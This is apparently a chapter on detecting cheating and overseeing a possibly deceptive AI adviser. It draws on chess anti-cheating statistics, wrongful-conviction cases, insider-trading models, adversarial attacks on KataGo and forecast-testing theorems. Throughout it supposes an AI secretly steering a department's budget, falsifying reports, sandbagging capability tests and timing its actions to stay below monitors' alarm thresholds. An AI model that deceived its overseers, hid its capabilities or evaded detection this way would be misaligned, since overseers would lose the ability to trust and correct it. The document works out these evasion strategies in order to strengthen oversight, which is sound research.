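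Turk and Polson tried an e-process on simulated chess players. Their score measures whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult, as it might if the player consulted a computer. They set the alarm at 100, for a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and it never sounded in 400 honest matches of up to 60 games. It caught 98% of blatant cheats, in a median of 14 games, close to the 14.7 the formula predicted. (Their bets were not the best possible, so the growth rate in the formula was lower than the KL divergence.) In one match the alarm sounded after ten games, and nearly all the evidence came from two very unusual games. The agreement with theory is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how real people cheat, because the researchers wrote the program that simulated both the honest and the dishonest players.

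Turk and Polson also write that an e-process can follow any number of players without a correction, which is too optimistic when each player has a separate alarm. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm for one honest player, however often officials check. With 100,000 honest players and a 1% limit for each, officials could still expect up to 1,000 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1%, they would have to raise the alarm threshold from 100 to 10 million. Detection time depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so the expected wait for a blatant cheat rises only from about 15 games to about 51.

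### An alarm does not name a cause

A low false alarm rate makes chance an unlikely explanation for an alarm, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, including a mistake in the baseline. During the pandemic, FIDE's ratings did not change while many young players improved, so Regan had to estimate their actual strength. By his 2013 figures, a junior with an official rating of 2000 who now plays at 2300 should match the computer about 50% of the time, rather than the 46% expected from the official rating. After roughly 2,000 moves, that difference would bring the z-score for matching to 4 without any cheating. Collecting more games would make the junior look guiltier. An e-process would have the same problem, because Ville's inequality assumes that the baseline is right.

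The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, combined several errors. A court gave her a life sentence in 2003, after her colleagues noticed that she had been on duty for a striking number of deaths and resuscitations. A statistical expert had put the chance of such a coincidence at 1 in 342 million. He had calculated a probability for each of three wards and multiplied them, a method that makes anyone who has worked in enough places look guilty. If a nurse had an ordinary result on each of 20 wards, one that half of all nurses would equal or exceed, this method would give a probability of about one in a million.

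Fisher's method, a standard way of combining such figures, turns 1 in 342 million into about 1 in 1.6 million. If one nurse in a million murders patients, this correction alone would leave the probability of guilt at about 62%, even if the test caught every murderer. But 1 in 1.6 million was still much too small, because the expert's baseline treated all nurses and shifts as alike, although nurses work different hours with different patients. The statistician Richard Gill and his colleagues later showed that allowing for such variation could raise the chance to around 1 in 25.

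The records were also unreliable, because investigators already suspected de Berk when they decided which incidents were suspicious, and they looked hardest at her shifts. A simpler comparison would have helped her, since six children died on the ward where the case began in the three years when she worked there, and seven in the three years before. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2004, saying that it relied on medical evidence rather than the calculation. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and a court acquitted her in 2010, after medical experts found that the deaths could have been natural.

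In the Post Office scandal, the discrepancies were real, but the Post Office blamed the wrong party. From 1999 British post offices used Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon showed, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself brought. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the convictions.

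A shortfall at one branch could not show whether the sub-postmaster or the Horizon software was responsible, but the pattern across branches could have. Hundreds of people with good records appeared to start stealing after the same software arrived, and investigators often found no trace of the money. But many sub-postmasters who called the helpline recall being told that nobody else had the problem. More months of Horizon data would only have added to the apparent thefts, so the Post Office needed a record of transactions from a source other than Horizon.

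The lack of an alarm is also ambiguous. In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16, but denied doing so since. The website Chess.com then alleged that he had cheated in more than 100 online games, and Regan largely endorsed its report. But Time reported that when the tournament's organisers asked Regan about Niemann's recent play, he found it within the expected range for Niemann's rating.

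Regan did not claim that this cleared Niemann. He told Time that he typically needs at least four games to see a pattern, and that a player who took help once or twice in a game could escape his test. If a test would catch only a tenth of such cheats, a normal result lowers the odds of cheating by only about a tenth, so people could read the statistics without changing their minds, whether or not they already trusted Niemann. Niemann sued Carlsen and Chess.com, and they settled in 2023. Carlsen then acknowledged Chess.com's finding that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in his game against Niemann.

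### Choosing a response

An alarm leaves the cause uncertain, so an overseer needs a response between ignoring it and treating it as proof of guilt. The receiver in the ultimatum game could only refuse every later offer, but a human overseer can begin with less drastic steps.

Suppose an alarm goes off about the AI that runs the roads budget. For each response, the department estimates the cost over the next year if the AI is honest and the net savings if the AI is steering. The figures are invented, but a real department could estimate its own.

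| Response | Cost if honest | Saving if steering | Best when the probability of steering is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data, such as extra road samples | $2,000 | $100,000 | 2–8% |
| Retest under closer watch, with staff checking a sample of its decisions | $20,000 | $300,000 | 8–21% |
| Limit the stakes, with a human signature on every contract | $100,000 | $600,000 | 21–67% |
| Stop using the AI | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | above 67% |

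Moving to the next response is worthwhile when the probability of steering exceeds

extra cost / (extra cost + extra saving)

Compared with limiting the stakes, stopping the AI costs $800,000 more if it is honest and saves $400,000 more if it is steering. The department should therefore stop it only when the probability of steering exceeds 800/(800 + 400), or 67%. If an alarm leaves the department 61% sure that the AI is steering, that justifies requiring the signatures but not shutting the AI down. If steering could do irreversible damage, and stopping therefore saved $40 million more, the department should stop the AI at a probability of only 2%, and accept that most of the systems it stopped would be honest.

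A retest can change the probability of steering a lot. Suppose the department starts at 61% and runs a second, independent test that flags 2.3% of honest systems and half of steering ones. A second alarm would raise the probability to about 97%, and a pass would lower it to about 45%. The second test's false-alarm rate is unremarkable, but an alarm is strong evidence because the department chose the suspect before seeing the new data, as Jacob and Levitt did in Chicago. A pass proves little, however, if the AI behaves better when it is watched more closely.

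The retest should also change whatever might have been wrong the first time. If the alarm came from comparing costs with other cities, the department could compare them with contracts its own staff negotiated. If the alarm came from the AI's accounts, the department should check the bank's records. Fresh data from the same source, compared with the same baseline, can rule out bad luck, but it would not have helped the junior player or the sub-postmasters.

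The overseer should also consider the harm a false alarm does to others. The Post Office could treat false alarms as minor because the sub-postmasters suffered the consequences, in some cases prison. A public accusation can do great damage before anyone has checked the evidence. In July 2026 FIDE's ethics commission gave the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik a two-year ban, half of it suspended and open to appeal, over a series of public statements about David Navara, the late Daniel Naroditsky and other players. FIDE said that linking named players to suspicions of cheating without sufficient verification had exposed them to unjustified harm. The commission did not rule on whether Kramnik's statistical method worked, because he had not fully disclosed it. Kramnik had faced such suspicions himself in 2006, when his frequent visits to the bathroom during a game set off rumours. Regan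 examined the moves and found that they did not justify the accusation.

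## How much is lost before the alarm sounds

An opponent keeps whatever it takes before an alarm sounds. If it is patient, it can take a little at a time and hide the losses among ordinary bad luck. It can also take everything at once, in which case the overseer finds out quickly but too late to prevent the loss.

### Slow steering

Suppose a department's decisions succeed half the time with honest advice, and its AI secretly lowers that rate. The table shows the average number of cases needed to collect 100-to-1 evidence, meaning results 100 times as probable under steering as under honesty. Each figure is ln(100) divided by the KL divergence, which is the average evidence gained per case.

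| Success rate under steering | Cases needed | Time at ten cases a day | Successes lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 230 | 23 days | 23 |
| 45% | 920 | 3 months | 46 |
| 47.5% | 3,700 | 1 year | 92 |
| 49% | 23,000 | 6 years | 230 |

If the AI lowers the rate by a small amount d, the KL divergence is about 2d², so the alarm takes about 2.3/d² cases to sound. With an average loss of d per case, the total loss before the alarm is about 2.3/d. Halving d therefore quadruples the wait and doubles the total loss.

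Over a fixed period, though, the loss has a limit. An opponent that wants to keep the expected evidence below 100 to 1 can take about 92 successes from the department in a year of 3,650 cases, and about 183 in four years. The limit grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the maximum share of cases lost falls from 2.5% over one year to 1.25% over four.

These are best-case figures, because they assume that the baseline is correct and doesn't change, and that the overseer has correctly guessed the size of the effect.

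The time it takes to detect a drop in success depends on noise as well as on the size of the drop. If honest advice succeeded 99% of the time, a fall to 98% would take about 1,200 cases to detect, compared with 23,000 for a fall from 50% to 49%. Finding a less noisy measure of success may help an overseer more than years of extra data.

### A few moves in a chess game

A chess cheat can gain a lot from very little help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had the chess program Stockfish play itself at a reduced strength of 1500 Elo, a little above beginner level. In some games, White received one or two moves from full-strength Stockfish, which plays better than the world champion. Each average score comes from a million games, with a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

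| Help for White | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One move at a random moment | 0.512 |
| Five moves at random moments | 0.585 |
| One well-timed move | 0.705 |
| Two well-timed moves | 0.822 |

Timing matters much more than quantity. One well-timed move is worth about 140 rating points by the Elo formula, and two are worth about 255.

People would gain less, because they are worse than the program at turning a good position into a win. Keren compared the program with human players of the same rating on the website Lichess and found that people scored about 0.08 less from similar positions. Subtracting this gives about 0.63 for a person who receives one move, which is still a large improvement.

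How soon would a test of the moves catch such a player? Turk and Polson's simulated e-process caught nearly all blatant cheats. They also simulated a cheat who takes help only after the hardest positions, in matches of 40 games with 40 moves each.

| Assisted moves per game | Cheats caught within 40 games |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Turk and Polson estimate that cheating becomes detectable when a player cheats on between a fifth and a third of their moves, but at a fifth the test still misses most cheats. A player who cheated on two moves a game would be far below that threshold.

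More games might not help either, because an e-process gains capital only if the cheating is strong enough to make its bets profitable. In the main simulations, where help is spread over the whole game, the test caught a moderate level of help 46% of the time in 60 games, and its capital's growth rate was already close to zero. With weaker help the capital presumably shrinks on average, so an alarm would become less likely as the match went on.

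### What averages miss

Some cheating does not show up in averages. Turk and Polson simulated honest games with roughly Magnus Carlsen's average accuracy, then rearranged the quality of the moves so that the best ones came where the game was hardest. The rearranged player matches the computer's moves as often as the original player and has the same average error. A z-score like Regan's is −1.05 before and after the change, so it cannot distinguish the two players.

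Their own score, which looks for accuracy that rises just after a hard position, does take account of order:

A = ½ Σ qₜ(cₜ₋₁ − cₜ₊₁)

Here qₜ is the quality of move t, and cₜ₋₁ and cₜ₊₁ are the difficulty of the positions at the player's previous and next moves. A good move raises A when difficulty is falling, and A should average about zero for an honest player. The alarm caught 61% of the rearranged players within 40 games, and half of those within 19. It flagged 0.3% of honest matches.

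The order-based test is weak at detecting a player who takes a little help on every move, because this raises the averages but barely changes the order. Turk and Polson measured how often each test would pick the dishonest game out of a pair, where guessing gives 50%. For help on every move, the averages-based test was right essentially every time and the order-based test 59% of the time. For carefully timed help, the averages-based test was right 49% of the time and the order-based test 95%. A test that combined them was right 99% of the time for help on every move and 94% for carefully timed help.

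The simulated honest players get worse when a position gets harder, and they never recover by concentrating. A real honest player who slows down and thinks hard after a difficult moment might produce the same pattern as the cheat.

### Results can reveal more than moves

A cheat who gets help with two moves a game leaves little trace in the moves but wins far more often. If we ignore draws and treat Keren's average scores as win rates, a jump from 0.515 to 0.82 produces 100-to-1 evidence in about 23 games. Counting draws would, if anything, shorten the wait, because they carry extra information. With one assisted move per game it takes about 62 games, and with the human estimate of 0.63 it takes about 170.

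A cheat can delay detection by cheating less often. If the player takes two moves in only one game out of four, the average score is about 0.59, and it takes about 390 games to gather 100-to-1 evidence. By then the player has gained about 30 extra points, while someone who cheats in every game gains only about 7 before the evidence reaches that level.

The calculation also assumes that the baseline rating stays fixed, but in practice it rises with the player's results. If a rating can change by up to 20 points a game, a common setting, the cheat's rating climbs by about 6 points a game at first. After roughly 30 games it has gained half of the 255 points, and once it has gained them all, the cheat's results match what the rating predicts. Officials would need to compare results with the old rating, and would then have trouble telling the cheat from a junior who has improved.

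### An insider hidden in the noise

A chess cheat's extra wins stand out if officials wait long enough. An opponent can be harder to detect if other people's random behaviour affects the same outcome. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a stock market with three kinds of participant. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade, but they see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell the insider's orders from the rest.

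Suppose the market makers expect the share to be worth $100, with a standard deviation of $10, and the noise traders' net order has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. In the simplest version there is one round of trading. The market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share in the total order. If the true value is v and the insider buys x shares, the insider's expected profit is

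(v − 100 − λx) × x

which is largest when x = (v − 100)/(2λ). The market makers expect the insider to reason like this. They choose λ so that the price always equals the share's expected value given the total order, which works out as

λ = 10/(2 × 1,000)

or half a cent per share. If the share is really worth $110, the insider buys 1,000 shares, the price rises to $105 on average, and the insider makes about $5,000.

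With only one round of trading, an observer could still notice that something was happening, because the insider's orders vary as much as the noise traders', making the total order variance twice that of noise alone.

The insider can remove this clue by trading gradually. As the trading rounds become more frequent, Kyle's model approaches a market with continuous trading. *Enlargements of filtrations and applications* (2012) explains that in this limit the total order flow has the same statistical distribution as the noise traders' orders alone, so the market makers could not detect the insider with any statistical test on the total.

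The market makers can't detect the insider from the day's total orders, even though those orders push the price all the way to the true value by the end of trading, because they don't know the true value. In the continuous version λ is one cent, so the insider steers the day's total toward +1,000 shares if the share is worth $110, and toward −500 if it is worth $95. Over many such days, the totals the insider aims for have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, exactly the same as noise traders alone would produce. The insider makes $10,000 on average, twice as much as in a single round.

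*Insider Trading in Continuous Time* (Back, 1992) extended the continuous model to other distributions of the share's value. In equilibrium, the insider never places a large order, because it would stand out against a stream of tiny ones, and does not match trades to those of the noise traders from moment to moment.

Other records would reveal the insider. Kyle points out that the insider's trades tend to go in the same direction from one period to the next, while the noise traders' do not. An investigator with a list of orders by account could look for that pattern. Once the true values became public, anyone could also see that prices had moved to them in advance. The market makers have neither kind of evidence while trading.

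The market makers still protect themselves through the price. Every order moves the price against the person who placed it, and λ, which sets how far it moves, is just large enough for the market makers' gains from noise traders to cover their losses to the insider. They therefore break even on average without identifying anybody. Shops do much the same when they raise prices to cover shoplifting.

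An overseer could copy this by discounting the AI's advice. If the roads department fears that steering costs it up to 2% of a contract's value, it could follow the AI's recommendation to switch suppliers only when the promised saving is more than 2%. The department would then miss some small savings that an honest AI had found, just as the noise traders pay for an insider they have nothing to do with.

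The defence requires a good estimate of how much steering to expect. *A New Approach for the Continuous Time Kyle-Back Strategic Insider Equilibrium Problem* (2025) notes that market makers may set prices for one insider strategy and then face a different one. In Kyle's model, doubling noise trading also doubles the insider's profit, so an opponent can gain more when outcomes are noisier. Breaking even on average helps only someone who can survive the individual losses.

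### Certain of winning until one move before the end

The Go program KataGo, which is far stronger than any human, lost games with almost no gradual decline to notice. Go players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo. These adversaries practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position.

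The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo looked few or no moves ahead, and the researchers blocked it with a simple rule. They then trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much better than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

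The adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it easily. KataGo is the stronger player by ordinary standards, but in these games, like the overseer, it faced a strategy it could not understand.

In a typical defeat, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring. By then KataGo could not recover. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

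Comparing KataGo's forecasts with actual results would have exposed the problem almost at once. If KataGo estimates a 99% chance of beating an ordinary opponent, a loss is about 97 times as probable against this adversary as against an ordinary opponent, and two losses in a row are more than 9,000 times as probable. Somebody supervising many games would know after the second loss that something was wrong, but the forecasts would not have prevented either loss.

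After the attack became public, KataGo's developer added examples of the trap to its training. Posting as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote that the newest network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture. He said the learning still had to "propagate backward" to earlier positions, where KataGo could still prevent the capture. An overseer who learns from past disasters may have the same difficulty, since the last step before a disaster is usually the easiest to recognize.

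Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. For one, they alternately trained an attacker and retrained KataGo to resist it, over nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's, in case the network's design was causing the blind spot. The table shows how each defended program did when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

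| Defence | Games lost to a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Examples of the trap in training, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The defences partly worked. The program that went through nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had trained against. An attacker trained from an early starting point won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The December 2023 version of KataGo lost 65% of games to a new attacker at 4,096 positions per move and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

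But each program defended itself mainly against the traps it had seen. Most of the new attacks still captured a ring, with a different size or arrangement of stones inside, and people find them all about equally easy to avoid. One new kind of attack tricked the December 2023 version into giving away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger variety of attacks might work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

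### When there is only one action

KataGo can lose a game and play another, but some losses leave no chance to try again. If the roads department's AI sent the whole annual budget to an untraceable foreign account, the department would notice immediately, but the alarm would be useless because the money would already be gone.

A long record without theft can leave room for a large expected loss. If 10,000 payments have gone through without a theft, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the theft rate at 3 in 10,000. If one theft could cost $50 million, the record is consistent with an expected loss as high as $15,000 per payment. This limit also assumes that the next payment is like the earlier ones. That assumption may be wrong, because an AI waiting for a payment large enough to be worth stealing would have the same record as an honest one.

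The result of a single decision is also weak evidence about what caused it. If a result this bad would happen with probability p under honest advice, seeing it multiplies the odds of steering by at most 1/p, and by that much only if steering was certain to produce it. For example, if a country follows an AI's advice in a war it would have lost one time in five even with honest advice, a defeat raises the odds of steering at most fivefold. A single event can raise the odds 100-fold only if it had at most a 1% chance of happening under honest advice. Theft of the whole budget would be that unlikely, but many disasters would not.

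Overseers can sometimes break a large action into smaller ones. The department could pay a contractor in instalments, or let the AI choose suppliers for one district before the rest. The department can use the detection times to decide how much to risk on each case. If it can afford to lose $1 million before the alarm sounds, and wants protection against a fall in the success rate as small as 2.5 points, a failed case should cost no more than about $11,000 ($1 million divided by 92). If a bank also holds large payments for three days, someone who notices a theft in that time can still cancel the payment.

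Other actions cannot be divided or undone. Nobody can publish a secret in instalments, for example, and take it back if the first results look bad. Before such an action, the overseer has no relevant results to compare with a baseline, so it has to use other grounds to decide whether to allow the action.

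## When the opponent knows the test

An opponent that knows how the overseer will test it can prepare for the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. Behaviour can also adapt to a test without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted to keep digital organisms from replicating too fast, so they measured replication during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast at all other times.

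Economists, statisticians and computer scientists have proved several theorems about how well a test can do against an opponent that knows it. Most are bad news for the overseer, but they rest on assumptions that the overseer can sometimes change.

### A forecaster who knows nothing

Suppose an overseer asks an AI each day for the probability of rain tomorrow and checks its calibration, for example whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which the AI said 70%. In 1998 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test, whatever the weather turns out to be. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that journals repeatedly rejected their paper because they thought the result could not be true.

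Calibration is a weak standard. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that someone who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one fails the test, even though those forecasts are more informative than a constant 50%.

Always saying 50% stops working if the weather turns wetter, so the ignorant forecaster needs a better method, which has to involve chance. An adversary that controls the weather could defeat any fixed rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points. The adversary can't do this to a forecaster who picks at random between, say, 45% and 55%, because it has to choose the weather before it sees which number comes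 up.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game against a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's calibration.

1. Suppose the rainmaker had to reveal its strategy in advance, including any probabilities it uses. The forecaster could simply announce those probabilities and would be calibrated, apart from rounding and luck.
2. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.
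3. The game has a fixed number of days and a limited set of permitted forecasts. In finite games like this, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. If a player can secure a certain average score by replying to any known strategy, the player can secure the same score without knowing the strategy, by choosing at random among its own strategies in the right proportions.
4. So a single randomised strategy keeps the forecaster calibrated against all possible weather.

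If the forecaster rounds to N evenly spaced values, N³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/N. For example, 1,000 days are enough to bring it down to 10 percentage points with 10 values.

### Stricter tests

An overseer could also check calibration separately on odd days, on days after rain, or on days that fit any other pattern. Foster and Vohra's survey reports that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass all such checks at once, even if the overseer includes every pattern a computer program could pick out.

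In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem goes well beyond calibration. He considered every test that gives a verdict after a finite number of days and has at least, say, a 95% chance of passing a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For each such test, an ignorant forecaster has a strategy with at least a 95% chance of passing too, whatever happens. The argument is the same as before. If the forecaster knew the true probabilities, he could report them and have at least a 95% chance of passing.

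Keeping the test secret does not help the overseer. The forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among the tests the overseer might use, and that mixture also rarely fails someone who reports the true probabilities. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that may run forever before passing anyone, as long as any failure comes in finite time and the tests use only the forecasts actually made.

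An AI can therefore withhold what it knows and still produce forecasts that pass the test. It may even be able to steer the listener's decisions while doing so. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) describes an adviser who wants to influence those decisions, as the prosecutor did with the judge, and shows that even an uninformed adviser can secure a certain payoff while staying approximately calibrated.

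### Changing the assumptions

These theorems apply to an overseer who rules nothing out. Any pattern of weather might be the true one, so for every pattern, the test must be able to pass a forecaster who predicts it. An overseer with a baseline is in a much stronger position. If honest tosses come from a fair coin, 600 heads in 1,000 is very strong evidence that the tosses weren't honest, whatever the forecaster predicted.

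A test restricted in this way may reject the truth if it is not on the list of theories. The restriction also has to be the right kind. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, consider processes in which the order of outcomes does not matter, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. Even with this restriction, an ignorant forecaster can exploit an overseer who has limited data. Foster and Vohra describe a more demanding test that requires the forecaster to name a date by which it will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies sharply. This works if nature is learnable in that sense.

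The overseer can also compare forecasters. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time. Another method, cross-calibration, checks how often it rained on the days when one expert forecast a 70% chance of rain and the other forecast 20%. If it rained on about 70% of those days, that would count against the second expert. But if neither expert knows the truth, both can produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

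Limited computing power can also stop an ignorant forecaster from passing, because finding the strategy that passes may take an enormous calculation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, for which there is probably no efficient method. This is less reassuring when the overseer has less computing power than the forecaster. Foster and Vohra suggest being sceptical when a forecaster far more complicated than the test passes it, which describes most tests of a strong AI by a weaker overseer.

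Another solution is to also test what forecasters would have predicted if events had gone differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, use these hypothetical predictions to construct a test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass. An overseer can get such predictions more easily from an AI than from a human expert. However, the test requires an endless sequence of data, so nobody could carry it out in full.

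### Judging decisions instead of forecasts

Overseers often have to judge decisions without seeing what the alternatives would have produced. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) gives the example of a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends different ones. The public wants to know which side is better informed, but sees only the results of the government's decisions. Each side cares only about being judged the better informed.

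If both sides choose at the same time, the public can identify the better-informed one in the long run by scoring each round and averaging the scores. If one side can react to the other's choice, no such scoring rule works in general. An overseer who compares an AI with human staff should therefore record both recommendations before either side sees the other's.

A government that wants to win the comparison may also make worse decisions. When there are two options, no scoring rule that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and tossing a coin already achieves half. An overseer may do better to run such comparisons on low-stakes decisions.

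### Pretending to be weaker

While the ignorant forecaster pretends to know more than it does, an AI may also pretend to know less by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills, which is called sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) analyses this using the distinctions that each party can draw. If an agent cannot tell two inputs apart, it has to treat them alike. Its blind spots therefore divide all possible inputs into groups, and mathematicians call this division a partition.

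Mahran gives the example of a judge checking worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, but the judge reads only the final answer. The judge sends a solution to a model and passes the model if it sends back a solution with the same final answer. The example compares three models.

- A concealing model reads both the reasoning and the answer, but always sends back a valid solution with the same answer, as if it had not noticed the reasoning.
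- A model that really reads only the answer sends back exactly the same replies.
- An honest but weaker model misreads every 8 as a 3. It gives both the same reply, so it fails on at least one of them.

The judge cannot distinguish the concealing model from the one that ignores the reasoning. If the judge treats failure as a sign of concealment, it accuses the honest weak model and clears the concealing one. Mahran proves that this happens in general when the judge tries every input and the concealer imitates a model that can distinguish exactly what the judge can. Someone who checks such a detector only on concealing models might not notice the problem, because clumsy concealers sometimes fail. The overseer needs to test the detector on honest weak models too.

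A sharper judge would notice that the concealing model never reproduces a flawed solution. But the model that ignores the reasoning never does either, so the judge still couldn't tell which of them was hiding something. If a model exactly imitates a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only its behaviour can tell the two apart. Behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it is unable to draw one. A developer who argues from such tests alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability is assuming that the model cooperated.

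The proof makes strong assumptions. The model keeps no memory between probes, so it always responds to the same input in the same way. The imitation has to be exact, so the model needs information about how the weaker one behaves and the ability to reproduce that behavior. To catch every weak model, the judge must test every pair of inputs that the model might confuse, which is impossible in practice. A model can also draw distinctions without having any skill, since a program that copies its input draws every distinction but can't solve anything.

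So far, real imitations have not been exact. Mahran cites experiments by Chloe Li and colleagues, who prompted models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the attempts that lowered the score, but it missed 16–36% of them when the models knew about it, compared with 2–6% when they did not.

### What other channels can see

Mahran's theory also contains a more useful result for overseers. Suppose the overseer gets readings from several channels, and the opponent can set the reading on one of them to anything. The overseer rejects any combination of readings that no real situation could produce. The opponent can then pass off one situation as another only if every other channel gives the same reading for both.

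In the roads department, suppose the AI writes the job reports, the bank records the payments and inspectors drill into the finished roads. If the AI reports 10 centimetres of asphalt where the contractor laid 6, the drill samples will contradict the report. But if the contractor worked by day and charged the higher night rate, the AI can report night work without being contradicted, because the payment and the asphalt would be the same if the work had been done at night. A camera at the site would expose this lie but a second team of drillers would not, because an added monitor helps only if it can distinguish situations that none of the existing ones can.

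The overseer can use this to look for gaps without knowing the opponent's strategy. For each channel the AI controls, the overseer can ask which lies the remaining channels would not contradict. Asking the AI to explain its own accounts adds nothing, because the AI also writes the explanation.

The result holds only if someone compares the channels, which the SEC's examiners failed to do in Madoff's case. The opponent must also be unable to influence the other channels, and the overseer must know which combinations of readings are possible. For example, an overseer who has never heard of night rates would not think to install the camera.

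### No regret, and still exploited

An overseer that deals with the same opponent repeatedly might judge its own policy by regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by taking the best single action throughout. Many learning algorithms guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that this guarantee does not always protect against exploitation.

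In the game below, the opponent chooses a row and the overseer chooses a column. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the overseer's. (The researchers use a vanishingly small number in place of 0.01.)

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the overseer always picks the column that would have earned it the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds, and the overseer settles on Left, which earns it a total of 5. Then the opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after about five rounds the overseer abandons it. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but it would have lost nearly 500 so far, so the overseer chooses Right, which would have earned 0. It stays there for the remaining 495 or so rounds, earning nothing, while the opponent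 earns 2 per round, or about 990 in total.

The overseer ends with about 0. Playing Middle or Right throughout would also have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have earned −495. The overseer's regret is therefore about zero.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. For each action, it takes all the rounds in which the overseer chose that action and asks how much the best replacement would have earned in those rounds. In the 495 rounds when the overseer played Right, Middle would have earned 1 each time, so the swap regret is about 495. In symbols, if rₜ(a) is what action a would earn in round t, and aₜ is the action taken, then

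regret = max over a of Σ [rₜ(a) − rₜ(aₜ)]

swap regret = max over π of Σ [rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)]

where π is any rule that assigns a replacement to each action.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the overseer has low swap regret, the opponent can earn no more per round in the long run than if it had announced its strategy in advance and the overseer had made the best reply. In this game that amount is zero. Algorithms with low swap regret exist, so an overseer can get this protection without understanding the opponent's plan. Low ordinary regret is enough if the game is zero-sum or the overseer has only two actions, but supervising a useful AI usually meets neither condition.

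To calculate either measure, the overseer has to know what its other actions would have earned, but a department that skipped an audit may never learn what the audit would have found. The cap also doesn't prevent every kind of steering. The judge who convicted 60 defendants, half of them innocent, had no swap regret, because acquitting all 60 would have produced just as many correct verdicts. The prosecutor had already committed to a way of investigating, and 60 convictions is the most the cap allows.

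### Rationing what the opponent can claim

One reply to these results is that imitating honest behaviour forces an opponent to give something up. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein used this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2007). Suppose people make many similar decisions together, and each person feels strongly about a tenth of them on average. If everyone may claim strong feelings only a tenth of the time, a person who wastes a claim on a minor matter has one fewer for something important. As the number of decisions grows, people have less to gain by lying, and the outcomes approach the best the group could achieve if everyone told the truth.

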